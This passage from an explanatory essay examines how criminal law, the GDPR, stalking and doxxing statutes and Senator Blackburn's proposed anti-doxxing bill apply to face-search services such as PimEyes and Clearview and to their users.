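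Campaigners have since tried criminal law. Notebookcheck's *Criminal charges filed against AI companies and their US executives* has a misleading title, because it reports a criminal complaint, which asks prosecutors to investigate but doesn't charge anyone. Prosecutors could still pursue executives personally, and an executive who wants to visit Europe may care more about an arrest warrant than the company does about a fine.

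The fines may still deter buyers, because a European police force would find it hard to justify a contract with a company whose database its own country's regulator has declared illegal.

### Moving the company

Clearview ignored the European fines but settled with the American Civil Liberties Union in Illinois. The Illinois law is not obviously stricter than the GDPR, but US courts can enforce their orders against Clearview because its offices, bank accounts and most of its customers are in the United States.

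PimEyes started in Poland, and during the Hamburg case it also claimed to be in the Seychelles, Belize and Dubai. Its owner is now EMEARobotics, a Dubai company, and Gobronidze, who owns both, lives in Tbilisi, according to Biometric Update. None of this changes PimEyes's duties under the GDPR to people in the EU, because the law applies to foreign companies that offer services there.

Moving does change who can enforce those duties. If a company has its main office in an EU country, that country's authority leads the case. If it has no office in the EU, every authority may act within its own territory, but none has an obvious company to inspect or bank account to seize. Hamburg and noyb spent years trying to determine whether a Polish office existed. The case lasted 64 months and involved four claimed locations, an average of 16 months each, which is far less time than the authority needed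 to reach a decision.

It isn't clear that PimEyes moved to escape regulators. It changed owners during this period, and a new owner may have ordinary reasons for a new address. noyb complains that Hamburg apparently never checked whether any of the locations were real, then treated the latest one as a reason to stop.

### Stalking and doxxing offences

Criminal law can apply to a person who misuses a search even if the search company is beyond its reach. The US federal stalking statute, section 2261A of the criminal code, covers someone who uses the internet to pursue a "course of conduct", meaning at least two acts, with intent to harass, intimidate or injure. The conduct must put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or be likely to cause substantial emotional distress. Britain's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also requires at least two acts, and its examples of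 stalking include following someone and monitoring their internet use.

These laws therefore do little about a single search. Suppose a man photographs a woman on a train, finds her employer through face search, and waits outside her office on two evenings. Waiting for her twice may amount to stalking, and prosecutors could use the search as evidence of his intent. If he only looks her up, he has probably committed no offence. The GDPR may not apply to him either, because it exempts purely personal activities.

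Doxxing laws can apply after a single post. Since 2021 Germany has punished people who spread someone's personal data in a way that is likely and intended to expose them to a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for publicly accessible data and three for other data. Since 2024 the Netherlands has punished people who spread identifying data to frighten someone, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder their work, and also people who obtain the data for any of these purposes. A face search could therefore be part of the Dutch offence before anyone publishes the result, though prosecutors would have to prove what the searcher intended.

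The United States has no general federal offence of this kind. It does prohibit publishing a federal officer's home address or phone number with intent to threaten, according to Biometric Update.

### The bill on naming federal officers

Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill, the Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, would extend this protection to officers' names when someone publishes them with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. In *Blackburn Sounds Alarm on Leftist Activists Doxxing ICE Agents* (2025), her office ties the bill to the ICE List and to the Nashville mayor's publication of several officers' names. The office cites an 830% rise in assaults on immigration officers, a higher figure than the one in her letter to PimEyes, but again does not link any assault to a published name.

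The best argument for the bill is that someone who wants strangers to turn up at an officer's house now only has to publish the officer's name, because readers can find the address themselves. A law limited to addresses and phone numbers does not cover this.

Noah Chauvin, a law professor and former attorney adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, considers the bill unconstitutional. He argues that it covers too much protected speech and punishes people for publishing lawfully obtained information of public interest. He thinks it would fail strict scrutiny, under which American courts require the government to show that a law restricting speech because of its content is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. He also argues that the bill is too vague and would obstruct access to the courts, presumably because people generally have to name the officer they are suing.

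The bill doesn't define "intent to obstruct", according to Biometric Update, and much depends on what the term covers. If a resident posts an officer's name during a raid so that a detained man's family can complain, a prosecutor might argue that she wanted to disrupt the raid. Blackburn's office says the bill is narrow and doesn't target legitimate reporting. Journalists would have to trust prosecutors to agree, and some might leave names out to be safe.

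The bill would also not regulate face search itself. In her letter of 31 October, Blackburn urged that any effort to combat doxxing should consider platforms like PimEyes. But PimEyes returns links and publishes no names, so her bill would apply only to customers who named a federal officer. It would not protect the woman whose name, classroom and home address appeared on 4chan in 2020.
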